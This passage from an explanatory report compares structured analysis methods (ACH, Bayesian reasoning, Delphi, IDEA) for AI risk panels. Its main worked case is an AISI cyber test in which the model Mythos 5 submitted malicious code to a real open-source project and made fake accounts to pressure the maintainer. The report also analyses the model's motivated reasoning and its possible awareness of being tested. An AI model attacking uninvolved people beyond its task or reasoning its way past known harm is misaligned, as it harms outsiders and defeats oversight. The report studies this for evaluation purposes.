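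Heuer also distinguishes disproved explanations from unproven ones, and he keeps the unproven ones on the list. This matters most for deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence reported no sign that a test was coming soon. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see signs of a test if India was hiding its preparations. An AI company that finds "no evidence" that its model behaves differently outside tests should ask the same question.

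### Why did an AI agent attack a real project?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

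Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did then, and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

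While it worked, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. There are at least three explanations for the attack:

- The model took the target for part of the simulation.
- It did not recognise that the attack would harm anyone.
- It recognised the harm and pressed on.

Each explanation would call for a different fix. If the model mistook the target for part of the exercise, testers could mark the exercise's boundaries more clearly. If it overlooked the harm, its developer could train it to consider the consequences of its actions. If it recognised the harm and carried on, neither fix would help much, because the model already had the information it needed.

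#### The institute's experiments

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) restarted the worst run from the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary, adding up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

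They then either let the model carry on, with another AI system making up the replies from the outside world so that nothing reached the internet, or asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran the task 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.

Järviniemi and colleagues did not draw up an ACH table, but a panel could fill one in from their findings like this:

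| Finding | Took the target for a simulation | Did not recognise the harm | Recognised the harm and pressed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original run, the model called the people "personas" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| With all 16 clarifications in the summary, it still attacked in every run | Against | Fits | Fits |
| When asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm real people | Against | Against | Fits |
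| Many attacks went ahead without any written reasoning about harm | Fits | Fits | Against |
| As an attack went on, it answered more often that the target was simulated, though it had learned nothing to suggest this | Against | Against | Against |

The word "personas" attracted attention because it sounds like an innocent mistake, but a model making excuses would use it too, so the word doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

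The second finding is the strongest evidence against an honest mistake. Someone who has mistaken a real person for an actor should become less likely to attack as the evidence of the mistake grows. With more clarifications, the model's answers improved but its attack rate didn't change. After about four, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise.

The third and fourth findings seem to conflict, since the model could identify the harm when asked but often went ahead without mentioning it. A panel could resolve this in Heuer's fourth step by splitting the second explanation in two. In the first version, the model couldn't tell that the attack was harmful, which its answers contradict. In the second, it could tell but didn't raise the question of harm while working on the task, which fits both findings. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios,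 Mythos 5 reasoned about real-world harm in 40 per cent of the runs in which it attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tried adding a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The order worked much better than facts about harm, but this result doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because a model might obey an order whichever explanation is correct.

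Most of the other models tested, including some from OpenAI, showed a gap between answers and actions similar to Mythos 5's, so an explanation that depends on a quirk of one model is less plausible.

#### A fourth explanation

The last row of the table counts against all three explanations. An honest mistake should not grow when nothing new supports it, and a model that overlooked the harm, or saw it and carried on, would have no obvious reason to change its answers. This suggests that the list is missing an explanation.

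Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning settles on whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. They asked the model whether the maintainer was real and sorted the bad reasons in its answers into 15 kinds. Every kind supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. These are four of them:

| Reason the model gave | Share of answers | Why it proves nothing |
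|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers use these assistants too |
| The maintainer invites feedback or contributions | 49% | So do many real programmers |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model had found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The model collected facts that fitted its preferred answer and didn't check whether they fitted the other answer equally well. Heuer criticized the same habit in human analysts.

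The one-sidedness of these mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so anyone arguing that had good reasons available and would seldom need bad ones. The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is better evidence. The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn in 25 runs, and had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge whether anything Mythos 5 had learned during the run suggested a link between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for a link in one. Even so, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated.

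A panel would find two reasons for caution in Heuer's sixth step. First, the outside world in these reruns was simulated, so the model might have had good grounds for suspicion, although its reasoning raised the possibility that its tools were returning simulated results in only 9 per cent of runs. Second, the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. If that writing doesn't reflect what drove the model's actions, most rows in the table become weaker evidence. The second row would be least affected, because it records what the model did.

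#### What would change the conclusion?

Heuer's last step is to name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong. The obvious one to check here is how later models behave. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

Better training would explain this improvement, but so would a growing ability to spot tests. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. The low attack rate is therefore as ambiguous as any other clean test result. Tests that the newer models don't recognise, or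 records of how they behave in ordinary use, would better distinguish the two explanations.

### Where ACH departs from probability theory

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical method for revising a probability given evidence. To compare two hypotheses, it multiplies the odds before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose that a panel is considering why a model failed a test. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the model lacks the skill and a 10 per cent chance that it failed on purpose. Three independent items of evidence then turn up, and each is twice as likely if the model failed on purpose. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of lack of skill. They fall to 9 to 2, then 9 to 4, then 9 to 8:

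| Items of evidence | Model lacks the skill | Model failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| One | 82% | 18% |
| Two | 69% | 31% |
| Three | 53% | 47% |
| Four | 36% | 64% |

Three items of evidence have raised the chance of deliberate failure from 10 to 47 per cent, but lack of skill is still slightly more likely. A panel using ACH would probably mark all three items as evidence against lack of skill and none as evidence against deliberate failure. It would then rank deliberate failure first, because the table omits the starting probabilities. This has the same effect as treating the two explanations as equally likely at the start, in which case the three items would make deliberate failure 89 per cent likely.

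A panel often has no reliable starting probabilities for a failure without precedent. Assuming that all the explanations are equally likely is also a guess, and not always a sensible one. The panel could state its own estimates and show how much its conclusion depends on them.

#### Counting one fact three times

The calculation assumes that the three items are independent. If all three are reports quoting the same log line, the panel has one item of evidence, and the chance of deliberate failure is 18 per cent. The ACH table would show three marks against lack of skill in both cases.

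Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated show how easily this happens. It cited the file for an AI assistant, the mention of AI tools in the maintainer's profile, and the speed at which the maintainer approved changes. All three are to be expected from a real person who writes code with AI. Even if using AI had been evidence that the maintainer was simulated, it should have counted only once.

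#### Ignoring support

ACH also discards information about how strongly the evidence supports each explanation. If an item has a 90 per cent chance of turning up under one explanation and a 30 per cent chance under another, an analyst might reasonably mark it as consistent with both. It would then have no effect on the comparison, although it favours the first explanation by three to one.

Counting only the evidence against each explanation favours vague ones, because almost nothing counts against them. Suppose one explanation gave an 80 per cent chance to what happened, while another would have fitted any of four outcomes equally well and so gave it 25 per cent. Neither has any evidence counted against it, but by Bayes' rule the evidence favours the first by about three to one.

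Motivated reasoning has no marks against it in the incident table, partly because it would fit whether or not the model talked about harm. A panel could make the explanation more specific by working out what it rules out. For example, if the need to finish the task is distorting the model's reasoning, the model should give fewer bad reasons when shown the same maintainer's profile with no task to finish. If it gave as many, that would be a mark against motivated reasoning.

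Heuer's preference for disproof resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But an explanation of one event is usually harder to refute. An unexpected log entry makes an explanation less likely, by an amount that depends on how unlikely the entry would be if the explanation were true.

Heuer anticipated some of this. He calls the count of marks "only a rough ranking", since some evidence matters more than other evidence, and he says the analyst, not the table, should make the decision. He also suggests that analysts may write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, which is the number Bayes' rule uses. A panel that filled in the cells this way, checked for repeated facts and added starting probabilities would no longer need to count marks.

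### What happened when analysts used it

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then used it on a problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

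The problem concerned a man from an imaginary region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these the man had. Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, and 31 per cent for the next most likely tribe.

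| Analysts who... | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were more thorough about the evidence, but they were no more likely to find the right answer. Most of them ignored the population shares, which are the starting probabilities in this problem. Half of the analysts without ACH took the shares into account without being told to.

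Only five of the 25 analysts based their conclusion on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method's fifth step requires, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Most of them didn't apply Heuer's rule about evidence against, so that rule can't be the only cause of the poor results. But a company's panel would probably get a half-day course too, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to how people would use the method in practice.

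#### The analysts' probabilities

The analysts also estimated, in a questionnaire, the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. Since he had to belong to exactly one, their estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. The average error on each probability was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for numbers picked at random. The analysts without ACH did better on both measures, but the differences could be due to chance.

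ACH did have one clear benefit. Analysts using it rated the usefulness of the 12 characteristics much more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and the true usefulness, against 0.17 for analysts without it. This advantage did not carry over to their answers. Among analysts without ACH, those who judged usefulness better also gave more accurate probabilities, but among those with ACH there was almost no connection.

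So the third step, which Heuer emphasizes most, seems to work, but the analysts lost its benefit when they combined the evidence. A panel could still use the table to find out which evidence matters, then combine the evidence another way.

#### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Simply adjusting analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent helped more than ACH. For example, if someone gives four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and taking 5 points off each brings it to 100. This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all of the gap between the analysts with ACH and those without. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, although pooling estimates is a separate method.

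Part of this gain was arithmetic. The same correction reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21, because four numbers that add up to far more than 100 can't all be nearly right. After the correction, the analysts still did better than chance, but not by much. Even so, checking whether a set of probabilities adds up takes a panel only a few minutes, and its members don't have to learn anything new.

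The correction works only if exactly one of the explanations must be true. That is so when a man can belong to only one tribe, but it may not be so for Mythos 5, which could have taken the target for a simulation in one run and ignored the harm in another. A panel would have to define its explanations carefully before making their probabilities add up to 100%.

#### Other tests

Dhami and colleagues review the earlier experiments, which were small. In one, with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. In others, with 27 junior engineers, people using ACH did not consistently do better than people using two other techniques. Some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it.

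Later results have also been unfavorable to ACH. Whitesmith (2019) found that it did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested 227 people on cases with sources of varying reliability, which are closer to real analysis than problems in which every fact is certain. People using ACH gave probabilities no more coherent than those of people using no technique, and both groups changed their minds less than the evidence justified.

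These experiments covered different tasks and kinds of people, and their results were fairly consistent. It would be hard to defend ACH on the grounds that it makes an individual's judgment more accurate.

### What its defenders can still say

Heuer claimed that the method leaves an audit trail, a record of what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment, but he did not promise correct answers. When people disagree, they can use the table to find exactly where, which is much more useful than knowing that one of them is "more worried". Two members of a panel might agree on every row of the incident table except the third, where one thinks the model's answer to a direct question shows that it recognised the harm, and the other thinks such an answer is weak evidence of what happens during a task.

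The record is useful only if it shows how people reached their conclusions. In the experiment with the tribes, nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own tables, so someone checking the tables later would have reached a different answer. A chair could catch this by asking each member to explain any difference between their table and their conclusion. Heuer recommends something similar, because he thinks such a difference means the analyst has left something important out of the table.

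Defenders can also point out that the tests hardly touched some of the method's main purposes. The tribes problem supplied the explanations, the evidence and all the probabilities, and its story included a truth serum that ruled out lies, so analysts had little use for the steps for finding missing evidence or deception. Nearly all the participants also worked alone, although Heuer meant a group to carry out at least the first step.

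#### Tests with groups

The best-known group test is the CACHE study (Convertino and colleagues, 2008), named after software that lets people at different locations work on an ACH table together. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, nine groups of three students received evidence in stages, with the early evidence favouring one explanation and the later evidence restoring the balance. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members had similar initial beliefs than in those whose members had different ones.

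This fits the findings on authentic dissent, but we can learn little about ACH from it because every group used it. Nine groups are also too few to measure the size of any effect. None of these experiments tests whether a group that fills in a table together reaches better conclusions than a similar group that just talks, which is what a risk panel would want to know.

There is better evidence for groups that use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for an event or a claim and each arrow shows that one influences another. People enter probabilities for each box given the boxes that point to it, and software applies Bayes' rule to the whole diagram. The network deals with both problems in the example of the failed test, because it includes the starting probabilities and shows three reports that depend on one log entry as three boxes with arrows from the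 same source.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested a system called BARD, in which members of a team build such networks and see each other's work as they revise it. They compared 25 teams of six to nine people with 58 individuals who had ordinary office software, on three reasoning problems over five weeks. The teams did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

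The comparison doesn't show what made the difference, because the teams had more people, special training and better software, any of which might have helped. The problems also had correct answers that followed from the information supplied, whereas a panel working on a new kind of AI failure would have to invent most of the numbers in its network. The software would calculate a result even if those numbers were bad. Drawing the diagram without numbers would still show the panel which of its evidence comes from the same source.

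### When the right explanation isn't on the list

Heuer admits that people are "actually rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities", and that a group can't choose an explanation it hasn't thought of. This problem is manageable for familiar kinds of failure. An aircraft accident investigator, for example, can start from the causes of earlier accidents. When nobody has seen a failure before, the true explanation may well be missing from the list, and the table will still rank one of the listed explanations first.

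The fourth step can make this worse. An item that counts against every explanation doesn't help to tell them apart, so an analyst who follows the instructions literally will delete it. But such an item may be the best available sign that the list of explanations is incomplete. In the incident table, this item is the last row, where the model's answers changed although its evidence did not. Heuer has analysts keep deleted items in a separate list, and a panel would do well to review that list before it reports, looking for anything that none of its explanations can account for.

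Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a panel gives its three explanations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. These add up to 100, which leaves no room for a cause the panel hasn't thought of. If the panel thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the true cause is missing, the numbers should be 30, 18 and 12. The leading explanation is then more likely to be wrong than right, which could change how the company responds. The 40 per cent would be a guess, because nobody can say what evidence to expect from an explanation nobody has described. Writing down the guess is still better than assuming the chance is zero.

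The panel can also try to add explanations to the list before it starts on the table. Heuer recommends brainstorming in a group, though the members should probably write their own lists first. A pre-mortem or a hazard analysis may add more. The experiments on ACH show little about how well a panel would come up with explanations. In the tribes problem, 48 of the 50 analysts identified all the possible explanations, but the problem statement listed them.

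## The case for separate estimates before discussion

In that experiment, analysts who used ACH came no closer to the right probabilities than those who didn't, but averaging everyone's answers helped a great deal. Advocates of separate estimates build on results like this. They think most of a group's value lies in its members' independent judgements, so members should write down their numbers before anyone speaks. Members then discuss their reasons, and nobody has to agree at the end.

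### What independence is worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each member of a panel typically misses the true figure by 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If ten members make independent errors, their average typically misses by about 6 points (20 ÷ √10).

Now suppose the members' errors are correlated at 0.5, because they have read the same reports or listened to the same confident colleague. For n people with a typical error of σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the typical error of the average is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Here that is about 15 points, slightly worse than the average of two people who err independently. Adding more members hardly helps, because the typical error can never fall below 14 points.

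A panel can do little about its members having read the same reports, but it can keep discussion from making their estimates even less independent. If everyone writes down an estimate before the discussion, the first number spoken aloud can't anchor the others. The panel also gets a record of how far apart its members were, which it would lose if the chair opened by suggesting 5 per cent.

Averaging estimates without discussion would waste information that only one member has. It would also leave misunderstandings uncorrected, since people can give different numbers when they have read the question differently. In the methods below, members therefore estimate privately, discuss or exchange written reasons, and then estimate privately again.

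### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual form:

1. A facilitator gives all the experts the same briefing.
2. The experts work alone and send back their estimates with written reasons.
3. The facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree, and what reasons the outliers gave.
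4. The experts revise their estimates, again alone.
5. The facilitator repeats the third and fourth steps until the estimates converge.

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a criminal will use a company's new model to attack a hospital within a year, and they answer 2, 3, 3, 5 and 40 per cent. The summary might show that the fifth person counted any attack in which the model drafted an email, while the others counted only attacks that would have failed without the model. Once the facilitator clarifies the question, the fifth person might answer 4 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using Delphi. It clears up artificial disagreement, as in this example, and it brings out genuine disagreement, because anonymity protects people from pressure to conform or defer to rank.

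That protection is only partial, because the summary still shows everyone what the majority thinks. If experts move towards the middle simply because it is the middle, they will agree more in the final round without knowing any more.

The Delphi method has a fairly good record against ordinary meetings. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In five studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that simply met and talked. They were less accurate in one study and about equal in two. They were also more accurate than the plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two, which suggests that the later rounds improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, and they warned that the typical laboratory version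 differs from the original method in important ways. These counts also don't show how large the improvement was.

Delphi's main practical drawback is that it is slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months. A panel that has to decide on a release within two weeks couldn't use it in this form.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, a modified Delphi method, has only two rounds of estimates and lets the experts talk to each other. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its four steps as they use them at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management:

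1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator collects the estimates, looks for the questions on which they differ most, and leads a discussion of the reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

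The experts don't have to reach a consensus because the group's answer is calculated from their estimates in the last step. This removes a reason for pressuring the last dissenter to agree. But the discussion isn't anonymous, unlike a Delphi round, so a junior expert may have to defend an unusual number in front of a senior one. A junior expert who gives in during the discussion can still return to that number in the private second estimate.

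#### Four questions for each estimate

For every quantity, IDEA asks for four numbers in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about how the answer could be very low or very high before they settle on an estimate. The fourth question lets them choose a range and then judge how likely it is to contain the truth, which is easier than producing a range that is exactly 90 per cent likely to do so.

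The ranges are not directly comparable, since one expert may be 60 per cent confident and another 90. A simple correction is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. If an expert gives a lowest value of 10 per cent, a highest of 40, a best guess of 20 and a confidence of 60, the facilitator can multiply both distances from the best guess by 90/60 to get a 90 per cent range of 5 to 50. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability curve to each expert's answers, which serves the same purpose and can also be used in a larger calculation.

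#### Does the discussion help?

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, asked them to estimate 14 future quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and waited for the true values. A group's pooled estimates almost always did better than those of its individual members. Discussion and revision improved both kinds of estimate, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues note in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) that Anca Hanea and colleagues had also found that the discussion made answers more accurate.

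These tests used questions whose answers became known fairly soon. They are good evidence that the procedure handles ordinary uncertainty well, but they can't show how it performs when none of the experts has experience with the event.

### How to combine the numbers

Suppose that five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe and, after a good discussion, still answer 0.1, 0.1, 1, 20 and 25 per cent. There are three common ways to turn these into one figure:

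- The **median** is the middle estimate when they are in order: 1 per cent.
- The **arithmetic mean** is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, which gives 46.2 / 5, or 9.2 per cent.
- The **geometric mean of odds** begins by turning each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and turns the result back into a probability, p = o / (1 + o). This gives about 1.5 per cent.

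The highest answer is nine times the lowest, although nobody has changed their mind. The methods also respond differently when one expert does:

| The five estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| One expert goes from 0.1% to 0.001% | 1% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| One expert goes from 25% to 50% | 1% | 1.9% | 14.2% |
| One expert goes from 1% to 5% | 5% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

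The median depends only on the middle expert's estimate, and the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. The geometric mean of odds depends on every estimate, including one from an expert who is extremely confident that nothing will happen. If one expert answers exactly zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the others answer.

The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If they understand the problem in roughly the same way and their estimates scatter around one answer, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a sensible summary. But these five look more like two camps. The three whose estimates average 0.4 per cent may think a catastrophe would require several unlikely steps, while the two whose estimates average 22.5 per cent may think one step would be enough. Only one theory can be right. If the panel gives the first theory a 60 per cent chance,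 in line with its share of the experts, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 22.5, or 9.2 per cent, which is the arithmetic mean of the five estimates.

A decision that depended on which of these the facilitator preferred would be hard to defend, so a split panel should report all five estimates next to any pooled figure. A company that would cancel a release at 5 per cent needs to know that some of its experts are above that threshold, others are below it, and none are close to it.

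### Two groups with the same briefing

In a pilot study in March 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used IDEA to ask how much an AI model would help a criminal group create malware. They told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking puzzles from the Cybench test, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the AI could reliably solve.

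The researchers split the experts into two groups, each with people from public and private organisations. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. On the easiest puzzle, one person's estimate fell from 75 to 30 per cent after discussion, and nobody else's changed by more than seven points. Some of the experts had misinterpreted the question, and a quick discussion is a good way to catch such mistakes.

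On the fourth puzzle, the discussion had a more worrying effect:

| | First estimates | Estimates after discussion | Average before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 52%, then 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 34%, then 33% |

Members moved closer to the rest of their own group, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. The gap narrowed slightly on the second and third puzzles, and five people are far too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what Sunstein's work on polarization would predict.

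Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware development is messy, so solving them shows little about real attacks. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen several experts in close agreement and not known that another group would have reached a very different figure. A company can easily check for this by splitting its panel in two.

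### Cutting a cyberattack into factors

In December 2025, the SaferAI team published a much larger application. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model divides the risk into four types of factor:

- how many criminals or groups carry out this kind of attack
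- how many attempts each makes in a year
- how likely an attempt is to succeed
- how much damage a successful attack does

The expected damage per year is the number of groups multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage per success. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the total is $50 million a year. If AI increases all four numbers by half, the total rises to about $253 million, five times as much, though no single increase looks alarming.

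The team then split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines and encrypting files. An attacker has to complete every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of each step succeeding given that the previous one did. Five steps at 80 per cent give a 33 per cent chance overall, and five at 90 per cent give 59 per cent.

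#### What the experts had to do

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models. In that model, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through its website, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates required four numbers, for a total of 200 numbers per round, as well as written reasons. There were two rounds, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between.

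The workshop raised points that the numbers alone would not have shown. On whether AI would create more ransomware gangs, some experts argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because established gangs have to trust newcomers. One of these gangs, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts replied that newcomers could work without an established gang by using old, freely available ransomware code.

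The experts' estimates moved closer together between rounds, but most of the disagreement remained. Lorenz and Fritz, who reanalysed the estimates, report that their measure of the spread within the panel fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. The estimates varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs, and this variation grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

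Murray and colleagues also checked whether people whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One person gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, which makes little sense if AI can only help. With 50 estimates to make, people probably gave some careless answers, and an extra round would not necessarily fix this.

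#### Attacks that nobody has tried

This design works best for familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues started from records of past attacks and estimated how AI would change the figures. For a kind of attack that has never happened, the recorded numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The team accepts that a completely novel threat would need a different approach. A panel assessing unprecedented failures can use the same multiplication, but it needs a pre-mortem or a hazard analysis to identify the failure paths.

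### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a much broader study in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, false information, unemployment and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

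For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments take no extra measures, and again assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers with the anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own answers.

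The experts also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus on these ratings only if at least 90 per cent of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent were exactly at the median. They had no consensus rule for the severity of harm. Instead, they averaged the experts' distributions, which they said a fixed threshold would not suit.

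With no extra measures, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 remained at 5 per cent or more.

#### What "18 of 24" means

Three features of the study weaken this result as evidence that AI experts expect disaster.

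"Catastrophic" harms include more than a million deaths, financial losses of over $100 billion, and damage on a comparable scale to things like democracy, so a risk can be catastrophic without killing anyone.

The figures are also arithmetic means, which a worried minority can raise. If 40 per cent of the experts gave a risk a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other 60 per cent gave it 1 per cent, the average would be 10.6 per cent, and the risk would count among the 18 although most of the panel thought catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

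The largest problem is who took part. Some experts nominated themselves. The researchers invited another 826, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of these (20 per cent) completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about it. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 200 give a catastrophe a 25 per cent chance and 800 give it 3 per cent. The true average is 7.4 per cent. If 40 per cent of the worried experts reply but only 15 per cent of the others do, the overall response rate is 20 per cent, as in the study, but the panel's average is 11.8 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent line only because of who replied.

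More rounds can't correct this, because people who didn't take part contributed no reasons to circulate. The experts also rated only risks in their own areas, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Comparing two risks therefore means comparing two different panels, and people may have chosen to study a risk because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their study is still a useful collection of reasons and shows which risks worry the people who work on them, but its percentages may not describe the field beyond this panel.

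### Panels simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. Murray and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds to estimate the effects of AI in the other eight cyberattack models. On the ransomware model, which the human experts had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower.

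In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi process. Five simulated experts, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst, made estimates and gave reasons. A simulated facilitator summarised these anonymously, and the experts then revised their estimates. The researchers mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

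Nobody knows the true probability that an imaginary gang will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz asked whether the panels passed tests that any reliable estimator should pass. They used three main checks:

- **Known answers.** They hid an AI agent's published score on a hacking test and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. On three tests, the two main models' average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 for simply guessing the average.
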